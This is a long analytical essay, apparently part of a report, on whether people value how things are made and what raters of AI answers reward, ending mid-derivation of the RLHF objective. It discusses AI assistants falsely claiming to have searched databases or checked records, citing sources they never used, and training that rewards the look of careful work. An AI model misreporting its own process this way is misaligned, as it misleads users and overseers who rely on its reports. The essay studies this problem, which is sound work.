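People also care how food and gifts are made. In *The Meaning of "Natural"* (2005), Rozin asked Americans how natural various things remained after different treatments, and found that how something had been processed mattered more than what it contained. Inserting one gene from another species lowered the ratings much more than domestication did, although domestication changes a plant or animal far more. *The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015) found that people liked products more when they were described as handmade, partly because such products seemed to contain love. This preference depended on the purpose of the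 purchase, and was stronger when people were choosing a gift for someone they loved than when they were choosing one for a distant acquaintance or simply wanted the best-performing product.

### When nobody names the maker

In October 2013 a vendor in New York's Central Park sold small spray-painted canvases by the graffiti artist Banksy without revealing who had made them. Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* gives the prices. The vendor's first sale came after four hours, and the customer bargained the price of two canvases down by half, to $30 each. Each was worth at least $150,000 on the art market. One buyer paid $120 for two, later learned that Banksy had made them, and sold them for $208,000.

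The Dutch forger Han van Meegeren did the reverse, painting *The Disciples at Emmaus* and passing it off as a Vermeer. It sold in 1937 for what Jarrett gives as £1.8 million, presumably in modern money, and lost most of its value once the forgery came out. It came out because van Meegeren confessed, not because the experts who admired the picture had spotted the forgery by looking at it. He confessed in 1945, when he faced charges over selling another supposed Vermeer to Hermann Göring, and he painted one more in front of witnesses to support his story.

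These were real sales, but they are poor evidence of what the buyers valued. A famous name raises the resale price, so even a buyer with no interest in art has reason to want a Banksy. Passers-by in the park also had good reason to assume the canvases were cheap souvenirs.

Blind comparisons of poems avoid the resale problem. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech readers rated poems without labels. They liked the AI poems more than the human ones (an average of 2.0 against 1.4) and thought they made more sense (2.1 against 1.7). But they gave lower ratings to poems they believed an AI had written. The paper concludes that bias about authorship drives the ratings, rather than authorship itself.

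The first half of that conclusion is doubtful, because nobody assigned the readers' beliefs at random. Disliking a poem may lead a reader to think a machine wrote it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) explores this possibility using data from an earlier experiment by Porter and Machery. In the part without labels, 230 people read five poems by human poets, including Shakespeare and Dickinson, and five by ChatGPT 3.5. They rated each poem before guessing who had written it. When people loved an AI poem, they tended to think a human had written it. Asking for ratings first helps, but it doesn't settle whether the liking or the belief came first. Participants had a consent form saying the study was about authorship, so they may well have been guessing as they read.

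### How much does an AI label change?

Random labels solve this problem. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023) describes an experiment in which 119 people rated 28 images, half randomly labeled as AI-made and the rest as human-made. The AI label lowered ratings by about half a standard deviation overall ($d = 0.51$). Ratings of how expensive the images seemed fell the most.

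Later work suggests the effect is real but usually smaller. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled many such experiments. Knowing that AI was involved had a small negative effect on feelings and valuation (27 studies) and on basic perceptions such as colour (6 studies), and a moderate negative effect on judgments of meaning and skill (26 studies). Results varied a lot. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, reports that the bias was weaker among younger people and stronger in online experiments. De Rooij told Dolan that many of the studies had presented AI as an autonomous artist, which isn't how most artists use it and may have inflated the effect.

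The largest study of writing is *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026), with 16 experiments and 27,491 participants. Telling people that an AI had written a text lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. Dolan (2026) reports in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that the researchers tried poems and prose, human and alien characters, and articles praising AI's abilities, but none of these reliably reduced the penalty. Readers were just as harsh when they believed a person had used AI as a tool. The best explanation for the lower ratings was that the writing seemed less authentic.

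*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable effect of labels on how 254 people rated stories of about 200 words. This doesn't contradict the larger study, because a study of 254 people split among three conditions could easily miss a 6% drop. Readers who thought more effort had gone into a story enjoyed it more, including when the label named an AI. But they may have inferred the effort from their enjoyment, so this correlation has the same weakness as the one for the unlabelled poems.

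The size of the effect also depends on how researchers ask and whether viewers are under mental load. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) compared a rating scale, used by 250 people, with a forced choice between two pictures, used by 102. The forced choice revealed a preference for human art that the rating scale could miss. In *Where does the bias begin?* (2026), the bias was about four times larger when viewers could think freely than when they were under mental load. Under load, pictures with human labels averaged 5.39 and those with AI labels 5.27. Raters for preference-based training normally choose between answers, which should make them more sensitive to how an answer was made, if they can see that. But they often work quickly, which may make them less sensitive to it.

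Language models acting as judges respond to these labels even more than people do. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) measured a bias towards text labelled as human-written of 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 points among AI models. In another test, 14 models judged writing by all 14, and the bias was 25.8 points. Judges sometimes praised a feature under one label and criticised the same feature under the other. Haverals suggests that models absorbed the bias in training, partly from human preferences, but the experiments did not test what caused it.

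The experiments show that a stated origin can change how people judge identical content. A developer can't use this bias directly, because both answers in a typical comparison come from an AI and would have the same label. The experiments also don't test whether a rater would prefer the answer from a system that had opened the laboratory records.

### People who care but don't ask

In all of these experiments, participants got the information about origin without having to ask for it. Ehrich and Irwin (2005), in *Willful Ignorance in the Request for Product Attribute Information*, studied whether shoppers ask about ethical attributes, such as whether the wood in a desk came from endangered rainforest. People requested this information less often than one would expect from how much they used it when it was provided. The gap was especially clear among people who cared about the issue, and Ehrich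 and Irwin attribute it to a wish to avoid upsetting news.

If raters rarely open the record of how a model worked, a developer could easily mistake this for indifference to what is in it. Some raters might still mark an answer down if the interface told them that the model had read none of its sources. Raters have less reason than shoppers to avoid bad news, since they aren't buying anything, but opening the record takes time and may mean rejecting an answer that looked good.

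People can also be told how a thing was made and still not act on it. Abel, an economist at Bowdoin College, had 654 people assess the beginning of a short story labeled as written by either a human or an AI. They then reported how much they would pay and how much work they would do to read the rest, with real incentives for their answers. The AI label significantly lowered their assessments of the story, but it didn't change what they would pay, how much work they would do or how long they spent reading. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing over AI writing.

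People say they care about human authorship, but this concern may have little effect on which stories they buy. Preference-based training uses people's assessments rather than their spending, so even a concern that doesn't affect what a rater buys will change the reward if the interface shows where the answer came from.

### Judging a maker or using a product

A label seems to matter less when people are using the content, such as when they read an argument, than when they are judging whoever made it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) compared policy messages that carried an expert AI label, a human expert label or no label. All three were about equally persuasive.

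Empathy is nearly the opposite case, since people who want sympathy usually want it from a person. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), participants thought the AI's replies were better and that more effort had gone into them, but they still tended to choose a human. A developer with only the ratings would conclude that these people preferred the AI.

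Four conditions therefore seem to predict whether people will care about provenance, though the evidence for them varies in quality.

| Condition | More concern | Less concern | Did anyone spend money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | Art, and goods that express something personal | Tools and ordinary goods | Mostly no. Newman and Bloom and Kreuzbauer and colleagues used hypothetical descriptions. Celebrity auctions are real sales but concern only physical contact |
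| Disclosure | Someone states the origin | Nobody mentions it | Banksy's and van Meegeren's buyers did, but these are single cases. The label experiments mostly collected ratings |
| Cost of asking | The information is already in view | People must ask, and may dislike the answer | Ehrich and Irwin studied choices in experiments, not purchases in shops |
| Purpose | Judging a maker, or wanting a human connection | Using the content | Abel used real incentives and found no effect of the label on payment. The persuasion and empathy experiments didn't involve purchases |

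The report on the town's wells falls on the "less concern" side in every row. It is a practical document, the rater usually sees no record of how the system made it, opening one would take time, and the reader wants to use the figures. On this evidence, most raters would probably not care about the process for its own sake. They might still care about it as a sign that the figures are right, though whether they should is a separate question. Most of these experiments can't show how strong that concern is, because they kept the object identical so that quality would not affect the result.

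## When is it a mistake to ignore how a thing was made?

A rater who prefers the checked report on the wells to an identical invented one may be showing good sense or only a prejudice. Experiments on what people prefer can't settle which, because people can be wrong about what matters.

### The case for indifference

Many things are no worse because of how they were made. A good hammer drives nails equally well whether it came from a careful factory or a careless one. Mathematical proofs are an even clearer case. A program called a proof checker can test whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Once a proof passes, the theorem is equally true whether the author was a professor, a language model or somebody typing at random.

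Philosophers have a general argument for this view. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a correct guess about the road to Larissa will get you there just as well as knowledge of the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out a modern version by Linda Zagzebski, who compares a true belief to a cup of coffee. We value a reliable coffee machine because it tends to make good coffee, but a good cup tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. Likewise, we value reliable methods of forming beliefs because they tend to produce true ones, so the method adds no value to a belief that is already true. Philosophers call this the swamping argument, because the value of truth swamps the value of the method. If it is sound, the figures in the invented report are worth the same as those in the checked one.

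Alfred Lessing made a similar case about art in the 1960s. He argued that forgery makes no difference to a painting's aesthetic value, because the painting looks the same after it is exposed as a forgery as it did before. Dutton recounts in *Artistic Crimes* (1979) that the writer Arthur Koestler thought anyone who pays a fortune for a Picasso drawing, but has no interest in a reproduction they can't tell from it, is confused at best and a snob at worst.

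Lessing did fault forgeries for lacking originality, since van Meegeren's fake Vermeers offered the twentieth century nothing new. Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, replies that a lack of originality can't be what makes something a forgery. If Braque had passed off his own Cubist paintings as Picasso's, they would have been forgeries even though their style was current. Artists also often borrow old styles without committing forgery.

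### What could be wrong with a perfect forgery?

Suppose you can't tell an original from a copy, but a laboratory has told you which is which. Nelson Goodman argued in *Languages of Art* (1968) that this knowledge makes an aesthetic difference to you even now (quoted in Allesøe, 2018, *Goodman and Cavell on fakes*). It is evidence of a difference you may learn to see, it turns your present looking into practice at seeing it, and it therefore changes how you should look.

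Goodman used the same idea to explain how van Meegeren fooled the experts. They had to judge a single unfamiliar picture. Once they accepted it, they used it, along with the other accepted Vermeers, to judge the next one, so each fake made later fakes more convincing. After he was exposed, critics could group the fakes together, and now an informed layperson can easily pick them out.

Allesøe, following an earlier critic, objects that Goodman never explains why this difference is aesthetic. Sorting pictures by author sounds more like an archivist's skill. Goodman's argument also depends on there being some difference to find, and two texts that match letter for letter have none. Goodman held that any accurate copy of a poem is as genuine as the manuscript. His argument is more useful for invented reports that only resemble checked ones, because a rater who learns which reports were invented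 might start to notice how they differ.

Irvin extends Goodman's point to other works. Van Meegeren gave his figures hollow eyes like those in photographs of 1930s celebrities, and while the fakes passed as genuine, this looked like a trait of Vermeer's. He also forged Frans Hals and Pieter de Hooch, so these painters seemed to share features that they didn't. Removing a fake from display doesn't correct all the false beliefs people formed from it.

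Dutton thinks forgery misrepresents an achievement. He imagines a listener who is thrilled by the speed and accuracy of a new recording of Liszt's piano studies, then learns that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the tape. The sound hasn't changed, but the listener's enthusiasm disappears. Dutton considers this reasonable, because the listener was admiring what they thought a person had done with ten fingers. He argues that every artwork is partly a performance, even a painting that nobody watched being made. Van Meegeren skilfully imitated a style three centuries old, which is a different achievement from Vermeer's.

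On this account, nothing is wrong with speeding up a recording if everyone knows about it. Listeners would give the engineer some of the credit. The account also covers deception that involves no copying. Dutton's example is a musician who announces an improvisation and then plays a piece he has composed and prepared in advance. He wrote every note himself, but the audience is wrong about what he did.

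Irvin doubts that achievement matters this much to a work's quality. A painter with failing sight might work through a small magnifying glass and have to hold the rest of the canvas in memory. If two parts of the painting don't match, her difficulty explains the flaw but doesn't remove it. We may admire the painter more without thinking the painting any better. This seems right, so Dutton's argument is stronger as a complaint about false credit than as a claim about quality.

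Carolyn Korsmeyer claims that genuineness is itself an aesthetic property. In 2009 the Library of Congress displayed Lincoln's original draft of the Gettysburg Address, and people queued to see it but not a facsimile that looked the same to the naked eye. Korsmeyer thinks that such objects make us feel in touch with the past, and that the sense of touch is involved even when the object is behind glass.

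Windsor, in *There is no aesthetic experience of the genuine*, accepts that the visitors had the experience but denies that genuineness explains it. A facsimile of the Address is also genuine, as a facsimile, so genuineness can't be what drew them. They valued the original because Lincoln wrote it. Contesi, in *Things*, a review of Korsmeyer's book of that name, gives the example of the Ise shrine in Japan, whose most sacred parts people have rebuilt about every twenty years for some 1,300 years. If worshippers value each rebuilding as the genuine shrine, contact with old material can't be essential everywhere.

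Even if Windsor is right, the Address is a problem for the swamping argument, which depends on the premise that an object's history matters only as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which people value for its own sake more than an exact replica. But hardly anyone values a table of nitrate levels in this way.

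### Snobbery and magical thinking

According to *Things*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sceptics suspect that loyalty to originals is a fetish or a kind of magical thinking, such as the belief in contagion. In *The Vanity of Small Differences*, Liao, Meskin and Fletcher (2020) tested how closely such beliefs correlate with judgments of artistic quality. The paper is named after an exhibition of tapestries by Grayson Perry. Perry designed them in Photoshop, and a Belgian manufacturer wove eight copies of each on computer-controlled looms.

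Liao and colleagues surveyed 286 visitors to the exhibition and 199 people online. In both groups, people who agreed more strongly that the tapestries contained Perry's "true essence", or with similar statements, also rated their artistic quality higher, by about 0.23 of a point for each extra point on the seven-point essence scale. The researchers had told a random half of each group about the looms before asking for ratings, but this hardly changed belief in the essence. The result is therefore only a correlation, and the liking may have come first, as with the unlabelled poems. Liao and colleagues are sympathetic to Korsmeyer, but they say their studies don't show whether valuing authenticity is rational.

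The charge of magical thinking is fair against anyone who believes in a transferable essence, but not against Dutton's listener, because whether the pianist played the notes at that speed is a matter of fact. Irvin also defends some of what critics call snobbery. When you can't yet judge a new work for yourself, it is sensible to trust an artist or critic who has been right before, provided you withdraw that trust if it proves misplaced. This uses a work's origin as evidence, and the same approach applies well outside art.

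### Four reasons that don't depend on art

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an AI assistant to review the literature on whether melatonin helps older inpatients sleep. The assistant writes twenty pages summarising forty studies and concludes that melatonin helps a little. It also writes, "I searched three databases and read every study in full." Nobody values a literature review for its aura, so any reason to care how the assistant wrote it must come from somewhere else.

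**Evidence of quality.** The pharmacist can look up the forty studies, but she can't tell from the page whether the assistant left out others, such as six trials in which melatonin failed. A record of the search would give her evidence of whether it did.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of all assistants search properly and produce a complete review 90% of the time, while the other half write from memory and produce one 50% of the time. If the pharmacist doesn't know which kind she has, the chance that her review is complete is 70%. Learning how the assistant worked changes this to 90% or 50%. But if a librarian has already repeated the search and found nothing missing, the pharmacist knows the review is complete, and learning how it was made gives her no further evidence of that. The swamping argument applies to this case. The coffee example is persuasive partly because we imagine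 tasting the coffee, so we already know whether it is good.

Where the studies got their claims also matters, because five papers that agree look like five pieces of evidence even if all of them took the claim from one poor source. *LaunderBench* (2026) tested language models on sets of five pages about a fictional claim that went back to a weak origin. Four models, including GPT-4o, presented the claim as well supported in 70% to 96% of cases, but in at most 4% when the material stated the reliability problem outright. GPT-5.5, o3 and the Claude models tested detected the weak origin. An assistant that fails to detect it will write a review that cites its sources accurately but is too confident in the claim.

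**The next task.** The librarian's check is much less informative about the pharmacist's next review. A complete first review makes it somewhat more likely that she has an assistant that searches:

$$P(\text{searches} \mid \text{complete}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.7} \approx 0.64$$

The chance that the next review will be complete is then $0.64 \times 0.9 + 0.36 \times 0.5$, or about 76%. If she knew the assistant searched, the chance would be 90%.

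Olsson (2007), in *Reliabilism, Stability, and the Value of Knowledge*, uses this kind of reasoning against the swamping argument. A good machine can make more good coffee, so finding out that you have one is good news even when the cup in front of you is already good. Olsson adds that a source's later mistake can make you give up a true belief it gave you earlier, whereas a bad second cup of coffee doesn't spoil the first. For example, an unreliable navigation computer might happen to be right at the first junction on your drive to Larissa. When it later sends you down a road that ends in the middle of nowhere, you doubt its first direction as well, and may stop believing it even though it was correct.

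The pharmacist is in the same position if her second review cites a study that doesn't exist. She ought to go back to the first review, but as Olsson says, people can do this only if they keep a record of how they formed their beliefs. Someone who will never use the assistant again has less reason to care how it produced its answer. That exception never applies to preference-based training, because developers collect ratings to shape later answers.

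**Wrongs to other people.** The assistant may have taken the whole review from a doctoral student's thesis without naming her. Even if the pharmacist lost nothing and a librarian would find every statement correct, the student has lost the credit for months of work. In *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, Silvello (2026) points out that scholars cite sources to give credit and show provenance as well as to allow verification, while most research on citation by language models treats it only as a means of verification. Silvello also wants the people who create and maintain datasets to receive credit.

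How much the assistant owes the student depends on what it took. Nobody owns the fact that a trial had 80 patients, but the student's way of grouping the trials and explaining why they disagree is her own work. Neither the pharmacist's satisfaction nor the accuracy of the review can settle whether she has a complaint. How often AI systems copy in this way is a separate empirical question.

It is a mistake to ignore how a thing was made when the process is part of what was ordered. The pharmacist may have asked for a search of three named databases because her hospital's drug committee requires one. If the assistant wrote from memory, she didn't get what she ordered, even if a real search would have found the same forty studies. She is like the buyer of dolphin-safe tuna, or the audience at Dutton's false improvisation. The assistant could have avoided the deception by saying it had worked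 from memory, but the committee would still need the search.

Citations can mislead readers about the process even without such a sentence. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested six small open models by changing a fact in the source text. If a model cited the text but didn't give the changed value, its answer had come from memory. This happened in 1.2% of the smallest model's classifiable answers and 15.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's, and within the Qwen family the largest model did it far more often than the smallest. Normally a model's memory and the source agree, so a reader who looks up the citation will find support for the claim. That is enough for someone who wants to verify the claim, but not for someone who takes the forty citations as a list of what the assistant read.

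### Where indifference does no harm

None of the four reasons applies to a computer-checked proof if nobody stole it and the mathematician didn't ask for a particular method. The checker has inspected every step, so knowing how the proof was made adds no evidence that it is valid. The checker will inspect the next proof too, so a bad method wastes computing time but doesn't get a false theorem accepted. However, the checker confirms only the formal statement it receives, so somebody still has to make sure that this statement means what the mathematician intended.

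Ignoring the process is therefore harmless where people can fully check each output and nobody is wronged. Few outputs meet this standard as a whole. In the melatonin review, the pharmacist can confirm in an afternoon that the forty studies exist, and in a week or two that the summaries are fair. But to find out which studies are missing, she would have to redo the search, the work she wanted to avoid.

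She will probably rely on the sentence about the three databases instead. Her indifference to how the review was made then becomes harmful, because an assistant that writes the sentence without searching gets the same approval for less work. If she ignored the sentence and used the review only as a starting point for her own search, the assistant would gain nothing from a false claim about its process, and it would matter little that she didn't know how it had worked.

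## What do people who rate AI answers reward?

A rater usually can't see whether a system opened the laboratory's records, but can see whether its report cites them. A citation suggests that the system looked something up, and anyone can check later whether the cited page supports the claim. Citations are therefore a good test of whether raters reward careful work or only the signs of it.

### Citations that don't support the claim

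In March 2025 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a website where people could question AI systems that could search the web. Two anonymous systems answered each question, and the user could vote for the better answer. In seven weeks 11,650 people held 24,069 conversations and cast 12,652 votes, which Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Search Arena*. The votes may influence future systems, since Miroyan and colleagues offer them as training data and give Olmo 3, an open language model, as an example.

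Votes don't record reasons, as *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) points out, so the Berkeley team had to infer them from patterns across many votes. They started from the Bradley-Terry model and added a term for each feature that might sway people:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \beta_k d_k\Big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the general strengths of the two systems, and $d_k$ is the normalised difference between their answers in feature $k$, such as length. The coefficient $\beta_k$ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The last column of the table converts each coefficient into the chance that an answer wins if the two systems are equally strong and it scores one unit higher on that feature.

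| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | 56.8% |
| Number of citations of any kind | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Citations that contradict the claim | Not significant | No clear change |

Irrelevant citations correlated with winning almost as strongly as supporting citations did. If that reflects what users respond to, the report on the wells could gain nearly as much approval from a link to the water authority's opening hours as from a link to its test records.

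The coefficients for the three kinds of citation come from a much smaller sample than the other coefficients do. The team took about 780 conversations, roughly 100 from each of eight kinds of request, and downloaded the cited pages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims and judged whether the cited page supported each one. Human experts validated some of its labels. If Gemini wrongly marked some supporting citations as irrelevant, the coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations would look more alike than they should.

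The analysis is also correlational, as Miroyan and colleagues say. Long answers have room for more citations of every kind, and users liked long answers. Systems that cite more may also cover more of the question. The data therefore don't prove that adding an irrelevant citation would win votes, though they show no sign that users discount such citations.

Miroyan and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude on their conference poster that users "are not sensitive to" the relevance and quality of sources. If users simply counted links, contradicting citations should have helped too, but they had no significant effect. Some users may have noticed the contradictions, or there may have been too few to show an effect.

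Users cared which sites an answer cited, but their preferences didn't track reliability. Answers that linked to technical sites, blogs, forums and social media were more likely to win, while those that linked to Wikipedia were less likely to win ($\beta = -0.071$). The team read some of the losing answers and suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or out of date for people who wanted the latest news.

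### Trust without looking

Unlike the votes, an experiment can vary the citations at random. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some saw answers with no citations, some with one and some with five. The citations were either relevant or came from other participants' questions.

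Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant, so a single citation seems to account for nearly all of the extra trust.

GPT-4 wrote each answer before the researchers searched the web for pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations pointed to pages the model had not consulted. People still trusted the cited answers more. Part of this effect may have come from timing, because the search made cited answers arrive slightly later, and people sometimes take a delay as a sign of work.

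Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the citations were random. In their regression, having a citation raised trust by 0.39 points and its being random lowered trust by 0.27, for a net gain of about 0.13. That gain is small given the uncertainty, and they don't report a test of whether it differs from zero. The analysis also treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so the true uncertainty is larger.

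Participants rarely checked where the citations led, which is better evidence. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for 193 of 1,976 cited answers, just under 10%. In the other 90%, a relevant citation looked the same as a random one, so participants can't have been rewarding relevance.

This also casts doubt on the 0.27-point penalty for random citations. If the penalty came only from the one answer in ten that people checked, they would have had to mark those answers down by nearly three points. But the checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. Most of the penalty is probably a chance difference between the 87 people who got random citations and the 110 who got relevant ones.

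People who checked citations reported lower trust, but checking may not have caused this. Ding and colleagues think people were more likely to check answers they already doubted. After checking, people trusted answers with random citations no more than answers with none (7.55 against 7.73, not a significant difference). Finding a random citation didn't significantly lower their trust in the chatbot's next answers, although by Olsson's reasoning about unreliable sources it should have.

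### What raters believe about the system

Raters can also judge the same behaviour differently depending on what they think of the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better if the car never drifts out of its lane, but the inland road is better if it sometimes does, even if the drive along the cliff went well this time.

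To test whether raters think this way, the team showed people 15 pairs of simulated drives, all of them legal. In each pair, one car saved time but left little room for error, and the other drove more cautiously. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither.

People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving did ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis also used only answers given with extreme confidence. Still, every group judged pairs from the same set, so the difference came from what people believed about the driver.

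That belief can be useful to a developer if it is accurate. Dandekar and colleagues simulated a rater who judged paths across a small grid with cliffs, and varied how often the rater expected the agent to move at random. When the agent never moved at random, a rater who knew this produced an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for one who expected random moves half the time. When the agent moved at random half the time, the accurate rater again did better ($-7.36$ against $-8.45$). But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, a rater who expected no random moves did best.

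These raters were somewhat like the pharmacist who wants to know how her assistant works because she will use it again. But they formed their opinion from one short video that the experimenters had chosen. Raters might likewise think a system is careful if it writes "I checked these figures against the laboratory records", and its bolder claims might then seem safer to them. This is a guess, since the experiment involved driving rather than text.

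### Can raters say why they chose?

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows why asking raters for their reasons may not help a developer. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected.

Participants didn't object in 91% of these 200 swaps, and many defended the answer they hadn't chosen. One person had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's name "the morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the rival answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it when people chose between photographs of faces.

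The 91% includes people who noticed but said nothing. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and some explanations fitted the original choice better than the answer on the screen. Paid workers may also hesitate to tell a client that its website is broken.

Wu made each swap after the participant had voted, so the experiment gives no reason to think the votes were wrong. Wu argues that undetected swaps would corrupt the training data, but that would happen only if a real rating system also mixed up its records. The experiment does show that a rater's explanation can be sincere and still have little to do with the vote. Someone who writes "I preferred the answer with better research" may be describing whichever answer is on the screen.

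AI judges had a different weakness. Wu calmly and falsely told 15 models that they had chosen the other answer. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. But when Wu reported a model's choice correctly and said the other answer was much better, the typical model changed its verdict about 91% of the time.

### Who checks the raters?

A developer who buys ratings is also buying a credence good. Each rating arrives as a click on A or B, which doesn't show whether the rater spent ten minutes reading both answers, glanced at their length, tossed a coin or asked a chatbot. In repair-market terms, a rater who reads too little is undertreating, and one who works for one minute and bills for ten is overcharging.

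The developer can't rely on disagreement to identify careless raters, because careful people disagree too. When three experts judged 100 of the Search Arena comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, leaving out ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels in a public Anthropic dataset 56% of the time, and the researchers who built that dataset agreed with their own annotators only 63% of the time.

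Some crowd workers have used AI to do their work. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had used a language model to write summaries. That estimate is old and a poor guide to how many use AI to rate answers. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary, so workers have less reason to use AI, but a choice also leaves less evidence of how the worker made it.

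Buyers try to screen raters instead. Dandekar and colleagues included comparisons with an obvious right answer, such as normal driving against a crash into a guardrail. They kept only the 146 of 259 people who strongly preferred the good driving and reported extreme confidence. The other 113 weren't necessarily careless, since an honest person might be only fairly confident. The check also catches only people who fail on easy cases, so a rater who asks a good AI model for the answer would probably pass.

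Reward models can apparently tolerate quite a lot of random guessing by raters. In other experiments, Wu trained two reward models on the Anthropic dataset after reversing some of its labels, then measured the average gap between the scores each model gave to preferred and rejected answers. Halving this gap took about 16% reversed labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Random guesses are right half the time, so 16% of labels would be wrong if about a third of all ratings were guesses.

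But people are probably more likely to guess when two answers are hard to tell apart, and this does much more damage than guessing at random times. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, while reversing them on the clearest 30% left most of it intact. A carefully checked report and a well-written but invented one will often be hard to tell apart.

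The developer might not notice the damage, either. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy on new comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With half reversed, the labels contained no information, yet the model still tended to give longer answers higher scores. The answer it scored highest out of 64 was no better than a random pick when scored by a model trained on the original labels.

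Rankings can be more fragile than reward models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* found that removing 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing AI systems, could change which model came first. Those votes were selected for their influence, not at random, so ordinary carelessness would have to affect a much larger share of votes to change the top model.

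### When raters do notice

Raters respond to more than appearances. In one part of the Search Arena study, the team compared the same Google model with and without web search on a general chat site, with citations turned off. Over 544 comparisons, users liked the two versions about equally, but they preferred the version with search for questions that asked for a specific fact ($p = 0.012$). The team examined several kinds of request, so this result could be due to chance. But it suggests that real research can win votes by improving the answer, even when nothing on the page shows that the research was done.

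On the search site, models that reasoned before answering tended to cite fewer sources than similar models that didn't. They often discarded irrelevant pages. They still did well, and users didn't seem to mind the shorter list of sources. One system from the company Perplexity won 66.6% of its comparisons with reasoning and 63.7% without, a difference within the margin of error, even though the version without reasoning cited more sources.

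People also seem less swayed by length and citations when they can judge the answer themselves. The coefficient for length was less than half as large for factual questions as for requests in general. The number of citations mattered most when people asked for analysis, and had no significant effect when they asked for practical guidance, such as help with debugging. A person can try out a fix for a program, but has no quick way to test an analysis of the Cuban missile crisis. Miroyan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits the economics of credence goods well.

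Expertise and clear instructions can also help. Experts told to look for copied ideas in AI-written research proposals have found them. Most raters have neither the expertise nor the instructions, so some buyers of ratings are turning to tools. Arena, which runs the Chatbot Arena rankings, has used AI search agents to check more than 2 million claims from its users' conversations. About 87% of the claims were true in general chat and 89% on the search site. Models that people preferred were only slightly more factual than others. This is partly because a model can avoid false claims by refusing to answer, which doesn't help anyone. Arena also notes that a long answer full of facts can win a vote while introducing errors.

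Arena now offers a ranking that gives these checks a default weight of 25%, with user votes making up the rest. This ranking would penalise a report with invented nitrate figures if the true ones were online. It wouldn't penalise a model for falsely writing "I checked these figures against the laboratory records", because Arena's system extracts only claims that it can verify on the web, and the web has no record of what a model did before it answered.

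## What should training on such ratings teach a model, in theory?

When raters reward the signs of careful work whether or not the work happened, training on their ratings teaches a model to cheat only if cheating produces better-looking output, succeeds more often or takes less effort. Mathematically, a reward that ignores how an output was made doesn't by itself favour dishonest methods over honest ones.

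### Equal ratings preserve the starting mix

Developers usually maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the model's drift from its starting point. For a single prompt, let $y$ stand for a whole run, including the searches and reasoning as well as the final text. The objective can then be rearranged:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

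$$\text{where}\quad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

$Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The divergence on the right is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best the model can do. Ideal training therefore multiplies each run's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results.

Now suppose two runs end in the same text, one after checking the water authority's records and the other after making everything up. The rater sees only the text, so both runs get the same reward and the same multiplier, which cancels:

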